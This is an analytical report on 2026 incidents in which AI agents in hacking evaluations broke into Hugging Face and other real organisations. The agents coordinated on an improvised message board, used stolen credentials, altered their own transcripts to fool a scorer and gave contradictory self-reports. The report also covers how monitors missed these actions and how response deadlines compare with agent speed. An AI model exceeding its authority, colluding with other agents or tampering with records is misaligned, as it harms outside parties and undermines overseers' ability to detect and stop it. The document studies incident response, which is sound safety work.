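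OpenAI discovered its involvement partly by luck. The activity that set off the alert on 19 July targeted OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have found out much later. Hugging Face might also have found out first, since it already had the server's name.

### Containment to 29 July

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts. They prevented ExploitGym from launching anywhere in the company and initially blocked all outbound network access from workloads in the research environment. They also cut off access to the package service, which OpenAI later removed from that environment. The company also began rebuilding the compromised systems.

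OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. By 23 July, its teams had reported shutting down all workloads involving the research model's family, and the company had locked down the corresponding weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) that involved the research model or models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain why this further step was necessary after the reported shutdown.

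On 29 July, ten days after the alert, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training. It had received little traffic, which may be why the teams overlooked it. A large developer may hold many checkpoints of one model in different places. To be sure they have withdrawn a model, responders need a complete record of these copies and the systems that can run them, and must check the traffic instead of relying on each team's report. OpenAI has since moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and deleted the original copies.

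### Separating the failures

OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on these evaluations. The company used them on many of its frontier training runs and on most internal coding work, but it had focused less on research workloads. OpenAI relied instead on security tools that looked for signs of intrusion in networks and accounts. Those tools raised alerts in June and July, but they could not show what the agents intended or how they were coordinating.

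Executives may have known about this gap. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation from September, describes emails that two employees sent to executives months before the breach, warning that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say that OpenAI added no security protocols. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously but recognises that it needs to move faster.

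The Times saw the messages, which makes this better evidence than the workers' recollections alone. The messages do not show that the employees were warning about ExploitGym or the research model in particular. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, concludes that OpenAI should replace its management. It is easier to support the narrower conclusion that if executives had heard the concern and chosen speed, the lack of monitoring was at least partly a decision, and better technology alone would not have corrected it.

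The on-call staff's judgement on 27 June was a different kind of failure. They had a correct alert and evidence that agents were communicating and moving through the network, but apparently no rule that made either a reason to stop. OpenAI now plans to list both attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents as triggers for escalation. Such a list might have changed the decision, because the staff would not have had to work out for themselves whether the behaviour was acceptable in a hacking test.

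The third failure was that knowledge of the message board did not reach the leaders handling the July incident, although the May team and the June responders both had it. A better decision by the on-call staff would not have corrected this. Had the leaders known, they might still have considered the rebuilt service safe and resumed the runs. But they would have had reason to ask whether agents trained with a message board would look for another, and to monitor the resumed runs for one.

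Of the three failures, I would not treat the missing monitor as the most serious.

The May team and the June responders learned of the message board without a reasoning monitor. Such a monitor would have given OpenAI earlier and fuller warnings, but OpenAI twice received similar information and let the agents continue.

### Would the current monitor have prevented the breach?

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The claim about detection is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential, and that this was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI also found that agents were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the test's scorer, and it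 saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

There was also enough time to send a warning before the breach. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, just over three days before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed confidential data to them at 04:38 on 11 July. A monitor that missed the first two days of activity could still have paged staff a day before the breach.

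But OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied. When it reviewed old training and evaluation runs, it used lessons from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI does not make clear whether its current monitor includes those improvements. If it does, the result shows that the monitor can recognise this incident, but is much weaker evidence that it would recognise a new one. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen.

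OpenAI does not give a false-positive rate with the claim either. METR reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 20,000, a monitor with perfect recall that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones would have produced about 200 false flags and 50 correct ones in the first few hours, when about 50 agents had found the message board. Once 1,200 agents had joined, about 86 per cent of its flags would have been correct. Responders could probably have coped with that. It is harder to know how many pages the same monitor would send during the many evaluations in which nothing serious happens, and those pages would affect how responders treated the ones from this incident.

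OpenAI's claim also counts only the time before the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July, about 44 hours before confidential data first leaked from Hugging Face's servers, agents broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. A page 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would fit OpenAI's claim but would have come too late to protect Modal's customer.

Most importantly, paging staff does not guarantee that they will pause the runs. Responders acting as quickly as they did on 19 July would have begun stopping the runs within six hours, well before the breach, but the runs would have continued if responders had reasoned as the on-call staff did on 27 June. The claim therefore depends on a change in how people respond, and OpenAI has since adopted a rule that they should pause severe cases they cannot dismiss within 30 minutes. Together, the current monitor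 and the new rule would probably have prevented the breach, provided that staff followed the rule and did not restart the runs too soon.

OpenAI's commercial products use a second model to review risky tool calls. In preliminary experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. The products' filters for dangerous hacking requests would also have flagged ExploitGym but, like Anthropic's filters, they would presumably have flagged legitimate attempts too.

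### What OpenAI's account leaves out

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted OpenAI to release more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee, and a public technical report.

The resulting report describes the agents' actions in detail, but Forlini notes that it omits the prompt OpenAI gave them, which would help outsiders judge which actions the agents could have thought were permitted. She also finds the report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from the company's systems, and regrets that it leaves out the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. The companion post partly addresses the last complaint by quoting a number of messages and passages of reasoning.

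OpenAI has published much less about its employees' reasoning than about its agents' reasoning. It has not said how the May team interpreted the message board, why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue, or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI could explain these decisions without naming anyone. Other developers could learn more from the reasons for them than from the details of a software weakness that OpenAI has already fixed.

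The outside investigation by METR and Redwood did not independently check the human decisions or the claim about the monitor. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed came from 7 July or later. The earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims. Their review of about 1,300 transcripts is still valuable evidence about the agents. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI does not say whether these included the monitor's performance.

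OpenAI's two publications, released on the same day, also differ on how far the company accepts blame. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, it writes that they "should have", which concedes that staff ought to have responded at the time. The evidence from 27 June supports the second wording, because the responders already knew that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation, so its account of these decisions was not yet complete.

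## What it takes to confirm that an AI system misbehaved

In July 2026 Anthropic took about a day to establish that its models had attacked three real organisations, and nearly seven more weeks to publish a considered view of why. Both steps are part of confirming that an AI system misbehaved, but a developer does not need to complete both before declaring an incident.

Confirmation involves six questions. Did the action happen? Was it outside the authorised scope? Did it have real effects? Did the model have reason to know that it was doing wrong? Was the cause the model, the task setup, or an instruction? Would it happen again? Declaring an incident starts the response, so before declaring one, a developer needs to settle only the questions whose answers could make the response pointless.

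The developer needs to know that the action happened. A monitor may have misread a command, or the agent may have described a plan without carrying it out. In either case, responders have nothing to contain. The developer can often settle this within minutes by checking a log from the system the agent acted on.

The developer also needs to know that the action was out of scope, because otherwise the agent was doing its job. This can be hard to tell from the instructions. Anthropic acknowledged in September that none of the prompts in its four incidents stated which systems the exercise covered. But a developer can only authorise an agent to attack systems that the developer owns or has permission to test. The companies that Claude attacked had not given permission, so the attacks were out of scope even though the prompts didn't specify the scope.

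Developers can declare an incident before they know its real effects, because people usually discover those through the response. By September, for example, Anthropic believed that all 15 systems that had installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sealed environments to check them. This makes the harm smaller than the number suggests, although one vendor's scanner leaked credentials that the model used to enter a live database. If Anthropic had waited for these facts before declaring an incident, nobody would have been assigned to find them.

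Responders can also wait to determine what the model had reason to know. The answer affects how the developer should retrain the model and how far to trust it elsewhere, but someone has to revoke the stolen credentials either way. Responders can likewise close an open connection and end the model's other sessions before they know whether a configuration error or the model's behaviour was to blame. Often both are, as in Anthropic's incidents, which required a configuration error as well as a model that would attack what it found.

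Whether the misbehaviour would recur matters most when developers resume the work they paused. Until someone knows, responders should assume it would. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July without knowing, and its agents were soon back on the internet.

### Suspicion, act or intent

A developer could declare an incident as soon as it has a credible suspicion. The response would start early, but most of the effort might be wasted. Of the example monitor's 1,416 flags on Anthropic's hacking tests, only about six were correct. If each flag led to a declaration that occupied three people for two hours, the responses would take about 8,500 person-hours, or 12 times the work of having one person check every flag. Responders would also learn to expect false alarms. Suspicion is a reasonable standard only where flags are usually right, as they may be for further runs of a test in which somebody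 has already confirmed an attack.

Waiting for a confirmed out-of-scope act avoids most of this waste and does not have to take long. AISI confirmed one malicious act and declared an incident within an hour of the alert, before it knew why the agent did it or how many other runs had gone wrong.

This standard can turn harmless breaches into incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the AISI case and attributes 17 events to Mythos 5, although nobody identified any resulting real-world harm. Training produces far more breaches. Anthropic used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, found a justification for ignoring it and then acted against it. These made up roughly 2 to 4 per cent of episodes for the five models it checked. Many were trivial, such as giving the answer that the marking scheme seemed to expect. At that rate, a million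 episodes would include 20,000 to 40,000 of them, too many for any company to run an incident response for each.

The standard therefore needs a threshold of significance, as in the US agencies' definition of a control incident. A developer could count acts that cross a boundary protecting other people's systems, data or credentials, or the developer's own ability to monitor and stop the agent. Such an act should count even if it did no damage, because the outcome often depends on luck, such as whether the folder an agent broke into held only test results.

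Waiting for investigators to establish intent would delay confirmation that a model misbehaved, though some people may prefer to wait because "misbehaved" sounds like an accusation. After the Hugging Face attack, METR said an independent investigation should cover, among other things, whether the agents deceived people and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could supply the basic facts sooner. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed even about what it means for a model to hold a belief. If Anthropic had waited for them to agree, it could not have warned the affected organisations within days.

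Requiring proof of intent would also favour a deceptive model, which could delay the declaration of an incident by writing innocent reasons for what it did. Requiring a confirmed act is the best of the three standards, as long as responders are allowed to pause an agent on weaker evidence.

### Four hard cases

The standards lead to different conclusions when a safeguard works, when the developer has misled the model, when researchers set out to provoke harm, or when the instructions are loose.

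| Case | On suspicion | On a confirmed, significant act | On established intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sandbox blocks an agent's attempt to leave | Incident | Near-miss at first, incident if the agent persists | Depends on what the agent understood |
| A model that was wrongly told it has no internet access attacks a real company | Incident | Incident | Undecided for weeks |
| A model does harm in a simulation built to tempt it | Incident | Test result, unless the act reaches a real system | Possibly an incident, with nothing to contain |
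| An agent with vague permission uses another team's key | Incident | Incident if the user had no right to grant the access | Probably never, since the agent can cite the permission |

Blocked attempts may be too common for each one to count as an incident. Anthropic gave its models simulated coding tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, and Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs. But blocking one route may leave others open. The agent that OpenAI's network controls stopped on 9 July found another way out. A developer could record the first blocked attempt as a near-miss and have somebody audit the run, then declare an incident if the agent tries a different route, because the first block will have given it notice of the boundary.

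In the second case, the developer's false statement partly excuses the model but does not reduce the harm to the company it attacked. Anthropic notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. A mistaken belief that it was offline therefore cannot fully explain the model's behaviour.

Misbehaviour in a simulation should not count as an incident, because nobody outside the simulation can get hurt and the researchers set up the temptation deliberately. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope, and an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. The result is alarming and should affect what Anthropic allows the model to do, but counting each run as an incident would only give developers a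 reason to test less.

The same reasoning does not excuse the attack on Hugging Face, even though hacking was part of the ExploitGym test. According to METR, the instructions clearly limited each agent to exploiting its target through one specified weakness.

Vague permission is probably the most common of these problems. Suppose the engineer in the invented case had told his agent to use whatever it needed. He could share his own access but not another team's, so using the other team's key would still be out of scope. Deleting the engineer's own files might be worse for him, but it would be harder to call unauthorised.

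Agents can assume they have permission well beyond what they were given. Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that it was allowed to attack a real company because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. When researchers replayed the run and asked whether it had authorisation, the model answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover such a system. A responder could usefully ask the user who granted the access and whether that person had the right to grant it.

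### What METR and Redwood Research could learn from records

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. METR took no payment, but its analysis used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators received the agents' transcripts, including their raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question or rerun the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away.

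The investigators therefore depended on records, and had to check whether these were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. They couldn't tell from this selection how many agents had found the message board but stayed out of the attack. When they pointed this out, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen because the agent had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated, partly from how often they found it, that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

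The records also had to be genuine. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler tampering, which is hard to see when it succeeds. An investigator should therefore compare transcripts with logs that the agents could not reach. Hugging Face's account provided one such check, and it matched the transcripts on when the company had shut the agents out.

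Logs can prove that an agent did something, but its reasoning often shows whether it understood the limits of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's servers but went on using stolen credentials. These admissions are strong evidence that some agents knew they were exceeding their authority. The evidence shows that such awareness was common, but METR often searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for it, too few to give a reliable rate.

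At least a fifth of the agents also showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool an automated scorer, which they thought would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR found no sign in this reasoning that the agents were trying to deceive people.

An important weakness of the investigation was that there was too much material for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the attackers. These analysts missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive.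 METR could not rule out that Sol was deliberately misleading it.

Such a bias would make the attackers look better than they were, so it weakens the finding that they were not trying to deceive people. It hardly affects the finding that they knew the attack was out of scope.

The behaviour had more than one cause. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets may be impossible to exploit as instructed, which pushed agents towards cheating. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from each other. METR had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 25 as partly following an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check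 these classifications carefully.

They could say less about recurrence, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

The agreement also limited what readers could check. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR reports that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where METR says so. It also admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting choices, though it stands by its findings.

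### Changing one thing and running the model again

Anthropic still had access to its models, so it could test explanations that METR could only infer from records. In a method Anthropic calls resampling, its researchers cut a transcript off just before an important action, edited one feature of what the model had seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If the model behaved differently after the edit, that feature had probably influenced its decision. The table gives the main results from Anthropic's September assessment.

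| Model | What researchers changed | What they measured | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record showing an established business | Acted against the real company's site | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a banner refusing permission | Acted against the real company's site | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | Acted against the real company's site | 69% | 0% |
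| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the sandbox | About 45% | About 45% |
| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one | Stopped within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Internal research model | Inserted a thought that the company was real | Stopped within ten actions | 5.5% | 100% |

Further proof that the company was real made little difference because Opus 4.7 had already identified it as real, but telling the model that it had no permission made a large difference. This suggests that stating the scope of every exercise would be a fairly simple fix, although it is also a problem if a model has to be told not to attack strangers.

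The results for Mythos 5 are more troubling. Stronger signs that its target was real, shown at the point where it chose to publish its package, raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted outside the sandbox about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package in every run only when a line in the results stated that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. If a belief that it was in a simulation had been driving its behaviour, the less explicit signs should have had more effect.

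This experiment is the best evidence against Anthropic's initial judgment, in July, that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's reason was that the models arguably had good grounds to think the systems they encountered were simulated. That is still a partial explanation, but the experiment makes it a poor excuse for Mythos 5's behaviour.

Resampling also made the one encouraging result less reassuring. Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model, the internal research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each further set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If its decisions depended heavily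 on earlier ones, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The task's set-up also affected the model's behaviour. When researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment was broken, it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its original target had shut down. The model's persistence was still dangerous, but the test's designers had not originally given it that option.

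The replayed transcripts in these experiments still contain the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it. In longer replays, another Claude model simulates the result of each command, and these results may be unconvincing. AI graders judged most of the outcomes, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate, so the fall from 69 to 23 per cent is more informative than the 69 per cent alone.

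### Asking the model and looking inside it

Investigators can also stop a replay and ask the model what it thinks it is doing, but the answers depend heavily on when and how they ask. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish its package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88 per cent of answers. By its 250th action the rate had fallen to about 15 per cent, and it was near zero when the model published the package. The rate rose to about 40 per cent after the software condensed the run's history to save space, so the answers partly reflected what was in the model's working memory.

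Asking the model for its reasons did not help much. When Mythos 5's responses acknowledged a small chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, its reply retracted the acknowledgement and stated that everything was simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7 per cent.

Anthropic infers that when two such answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes that the model had a settled belief to report, but a model whose view changes with the wording of a question could contradict itself without lying. Either way, the contradictions show that the model's answers are unreliable, which is enough reason not to use them to clear it of misbehaviour.

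Investigators can inspect a model's internal states instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations, the large sets of numbers a model produces as it works, into short plain-language descriptions. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19 per cent) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually come before particular words, found slightly more signs of uncertainty when the model called its environment simulated.

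Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down, but the first tool can produce false descriptions and the second yields only single words. Some of the first tool's descriptions also referred to the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was then openly arguing that its situation was simulated and would probably have carried on with the task, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic treats the evidence as inconclusive on its own. A developer could use it to decide what to investigate next, but it would be a weak basis for declaring that a model had lied.

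Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because its researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. That is sensible if the model is biased but honest. But Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5's stated confidence that it was in a simulation may not have been genuine. If a model may be deceptive, logs that the agent could not alter should come first. Admissions should count for more than denials, because a deceptive model has little reason to incriminate itself and every reason to claim a misunderstanding. Deceiving investigators is harder under resampling than in an interview, since the model has to behave consistently across many altered versions of events. But a model that recognised the replay as a test could behave well on purpose, so good behaviour under resampling would not clear it.

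### Finding the cause and testing for recurrence

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning. It found no single cause, but it did find that leaving out a set of impossible tasks had probably contributed. Anthropic had made these tasks impossible on purpose and rewarded the model only for accepting that they were. It trained one version of the model with the tasks and one without, and released the one without as Mythos 5. Employees had found that version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, within the usual variation between training runs.

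The company now regards leaving out the tasks as a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on more of these tasks. That model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that the training helps, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models that also lacked it.

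In the simulated hacking exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 31 and 33 per cent of runs respectively, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. In every such run, the newer models had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot show whether they would do the same to a real company. Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a model it had trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. This supports the suspicion that such training raises the risk, but does not prove that it caused the real attack.

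Anthropic had an obvious interest in these conclusions, and it has asked METR to investigate the same four incidents independently. METR's other work at the company shows how much the terms of such a review matter. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of its risk report, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors develop AI faster.

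METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might not have known how much they were taking on trust. Evidence about a past attack may be less useful to competitors than evidence about research methods, so Anthropic should have less reason to withhold it. For the Mythos 5 incident, outsiders can also compare METR's conclusions with the transcript Anthropic has released.

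## Who may pause an agent, and when they should

A responder who opens a flag has minutes to decide whether to stop the agent, with far less evidence than investigators will gather in the following weeks.

Stopping an agent requires both the technical ability and permission to do so. A company may also impose a duty to stop it in certain cases. A developer can have one of these without the others. When OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue on 27 June 2026, they apparently could have stopped it but seem to have had no rule requiring them to. In July the company's leaders had the authority to withdraw their research model, but one copy stayed in use until 29 July because nobody had found it. An engineer may know how to end a training run without knowing whether her manager would forgive her for doing it.

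An agent that is good at hacking is harder to stop reliably. On 19 July OpenAI's agents took over parts of the live evaluation system while responders were still investigating. A stop command sent through a system the agents control may never arrive. Responders therefore need a way to cut off computing power or network access that doesn't depend on anything the agents can reach.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, the company is building tools to halt evaluations. Responders who are paged may end an experiment, and the company expects them to pause one in certain cases. In August 2026, OpenAI was still planning to clarify its decision rights, meaning who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, order containment, coordinate warnings to affected parties and approve a restart.

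### Six possible holders

| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor | Seconds | The trajectory, but not permissions recorded elsewhere | No deadline to meet, but it may accept the agent's excuses |
| The session's user | Minutes at a desk, hours if away | What they asked for and allowed | Wants the task finished, and may have caused the problem |
| The on-call responder | Minutes, at any hour | Logs and signs of intrusion, but little about the research | Has to justify stopping an expensive run |
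| The research team that owns the run | Minutes to hours | How the task works and what normal behaviour looks like | Has a deadline, and may have made the mistake |
| Senior leadership | Hours to days | The whole company's position, mostly from other people's summaries | Release dates, revenue and rivals |
| The board | Days to weeks | What management reports | Answers for the company's success, though it is further from daily deadlines |

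Choosing who may pause an agent involves a trade-off between speed and knowledge. Only the monitor can act fast enough to prevent a single harmful action, but in the borrowed-key case it had no way to detect that another team had lent the key. The user could have confirmed this, but had gone home.

The research team's role is the hardest to decide. Its members can often explain an alarming log entry quickly, but they also lose a week's work if the run stops. OpenAI pages the safety, security and research teams together for its most severe alerts, so people who understand the experiment are in contact with people who have no stake in it. But if the researchers say that agents always do this in hacking tests, a security engineer may have little basis for disagreeing. The arrangement works best if any team can pause the run without persuading the others, and if an explanation of the behaviour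 isn't treated as proof that somebody authorised it.

Senior leaders act too slowly for the first hour, but only they can stop work across a company. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run. A significant number of workloads involving Astra, then unreleased, also stayed paused until they could meet a stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety.

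It isn't entirely clear what prompted that decision. Fortune reports that OpenAI's own policy committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In a later statement, OpenAI described the pause as acting, after the Hugging Face incident, on its commitment to slow or stop work that it cannot make safe. The policy and the incident probably both contributed, so the decision gives responders limited guidance on what would lead their own executives to stop a training run.

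Boards are better suited to deciding whether a company should train a certain kind of model at all. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the foundation's board oversees safety and security from outside management. A board can also protect responders by agreeing in advance that they may stop any run, which gives an executive worried about a release date less room to object at the time.

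### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced its rule on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and restated it eight days later in its two publications on the breach. The rule contains two 30-minute periods, which are easy to confuse.

OpenAI aims to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging concerning activity.

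The other is a deadline for pausing, and it applies only to the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary. These alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The teams may end the experiment immediately. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The 30 minutes start when the page goes out, according to OpenAI's companion post.

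People still have to carry out the pause. In August, OpenAI was still building infrastructure to end evaluations if paged staff failed to respond within "a short period of time", which it did not define. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe issues. CyberScoop's report that unresolved issues would automatically pause the work overstates what OpenAI had announced.

The monitoring that the rule relies on covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On 7 August OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used for the monitored inference.

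The word "conclusively" matters in OpenAI's rule because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the run. Under an ordinary rule, a run continues until someone shows that something is wrong. Under OpenAI's rule, someone can stop a colleague's experiment without claiming that anything is wrong with it, as long as half an hour wasn't enough to explain the suspected misbehaviour.

The rule is less clear about what counts as a false positive. The June alert was correct, because agents were scanning OpenAI's network, but the responders judged the behaviour acceptable. Another responder could repeat the mistake while following the wording of the rule, by calling such an alert a false positive because hacking is expected in a hacking test. OpenAI would close this gap if it let a severe alert lapse only when the monitor had misread what happened or someone with the authority to allow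 the action had done so.

### How the clocks compare with the agents

OpenAI allows itself up to an hour between the monitor surfacing a problem and the pause, in addition to the time the monitor takes to detect the problem. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows how much its agents did over comparable periods.

| What the agents did | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Obtained administrator access to OpenAI's package service and created two administrator accounts (26 June) | 22 minutes |
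| Extracted production credentials from Hugging Face and shared them with other agents (11 July) | 29 minutes |
| Broke into a customer's application on Modal after instructions appeared on the message board (9 July) | 5 hours |
| Went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers (11 to 12 July) | Under 13 hours |

The two shorter episodes would have ended before the deadline for a pause, even if the monitor had flagged the first step and paged responders immediately. In the second of these, responders who used the full half hour would have been a minute too late. The rule would have interrupted the two longer episodes. It can therefore stop a foothold from growing into a campaign, but it can't be relied on to prevent a one-off theft.

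Agents also make decisions faster than the people supervising them. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because this went beyond its task. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, and it complied. By comparison, responders have 30 minutes just to decide whether an alert is false.

The rule's half-hour deadline is still reasonable for a person who has just woken up and has to read a long trajectory. With a shorter deadline, most pauses would come from people who hadn't read anything, and software could make those pauses instead. For irreversible actions, such as publishing a package, a developer needs a monitor that blocks the action before it happens. A model that intended harm and knew about the deadline could also plan to finish before it.

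### When a pause is worth its cost

The argument for pausing an agent by default is that a needless pause usually does much less harm than an hour of real misbehaviour. The policy sounds too cautious to be workable because most flags are false.

Let p be the chance that the flag is true, H the harm per hour if it is true and the agent keeps running, and C the cost per hour of pausing an innocent agent. Letting the agent run has an expected cost of p × H per hour, and pausing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Pausing is better when the first is larger, which gives:

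p / (1 − p) > C / H

Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless pause costs $50,000 an hour in idle computers and lost work, and that real misbehaviour would do $5 million of harm an hour. C / H is then 0.01, so the developer should pause whenever the chance that the flag is true exceeds about 1 per cent.

Whether a flag meets that standard depends on the monitor and the traffic. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's hacking tests, 0.42 per cent of flags were correct, so a flag alone would justify a pause only if the harm exceeded about $12 million an hour. After a second monitor filtered the flags, about 7 per cent were correct, which would lower the threshold to about $660,000 an hour. On AISI's tests, where about 90 per cent of flags would be correct, the threshold would be less than $6,000 an hour.

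The same arithmetic supports pausing an agent when responders have investigated a flag for 30 minutes and still can't explain it. Suppose they can clear nine in ten false flags in that time and never clear a true one. If a flag that began with a 0.42 per cent chance of being true is still unexplained at the deadline, its chance of being true is now about 4 per cent. This rise, from below the threshold to well above it, occurs because false alarms tend to have explanations that people can find.

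But by the same calculation, waiting can be a mistake. If the flag initially has a 7 per cent chance of being true, waiting half an hour has an expected cost of $175,000, compared with about $23,000 for pausing the agent for half an hour. In that case, the responder should pause the agent first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's rule lets her do this because its 30 minutes are a limit, but people under pressure may well treat them as time they are free to use.

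### Where the argument is weak

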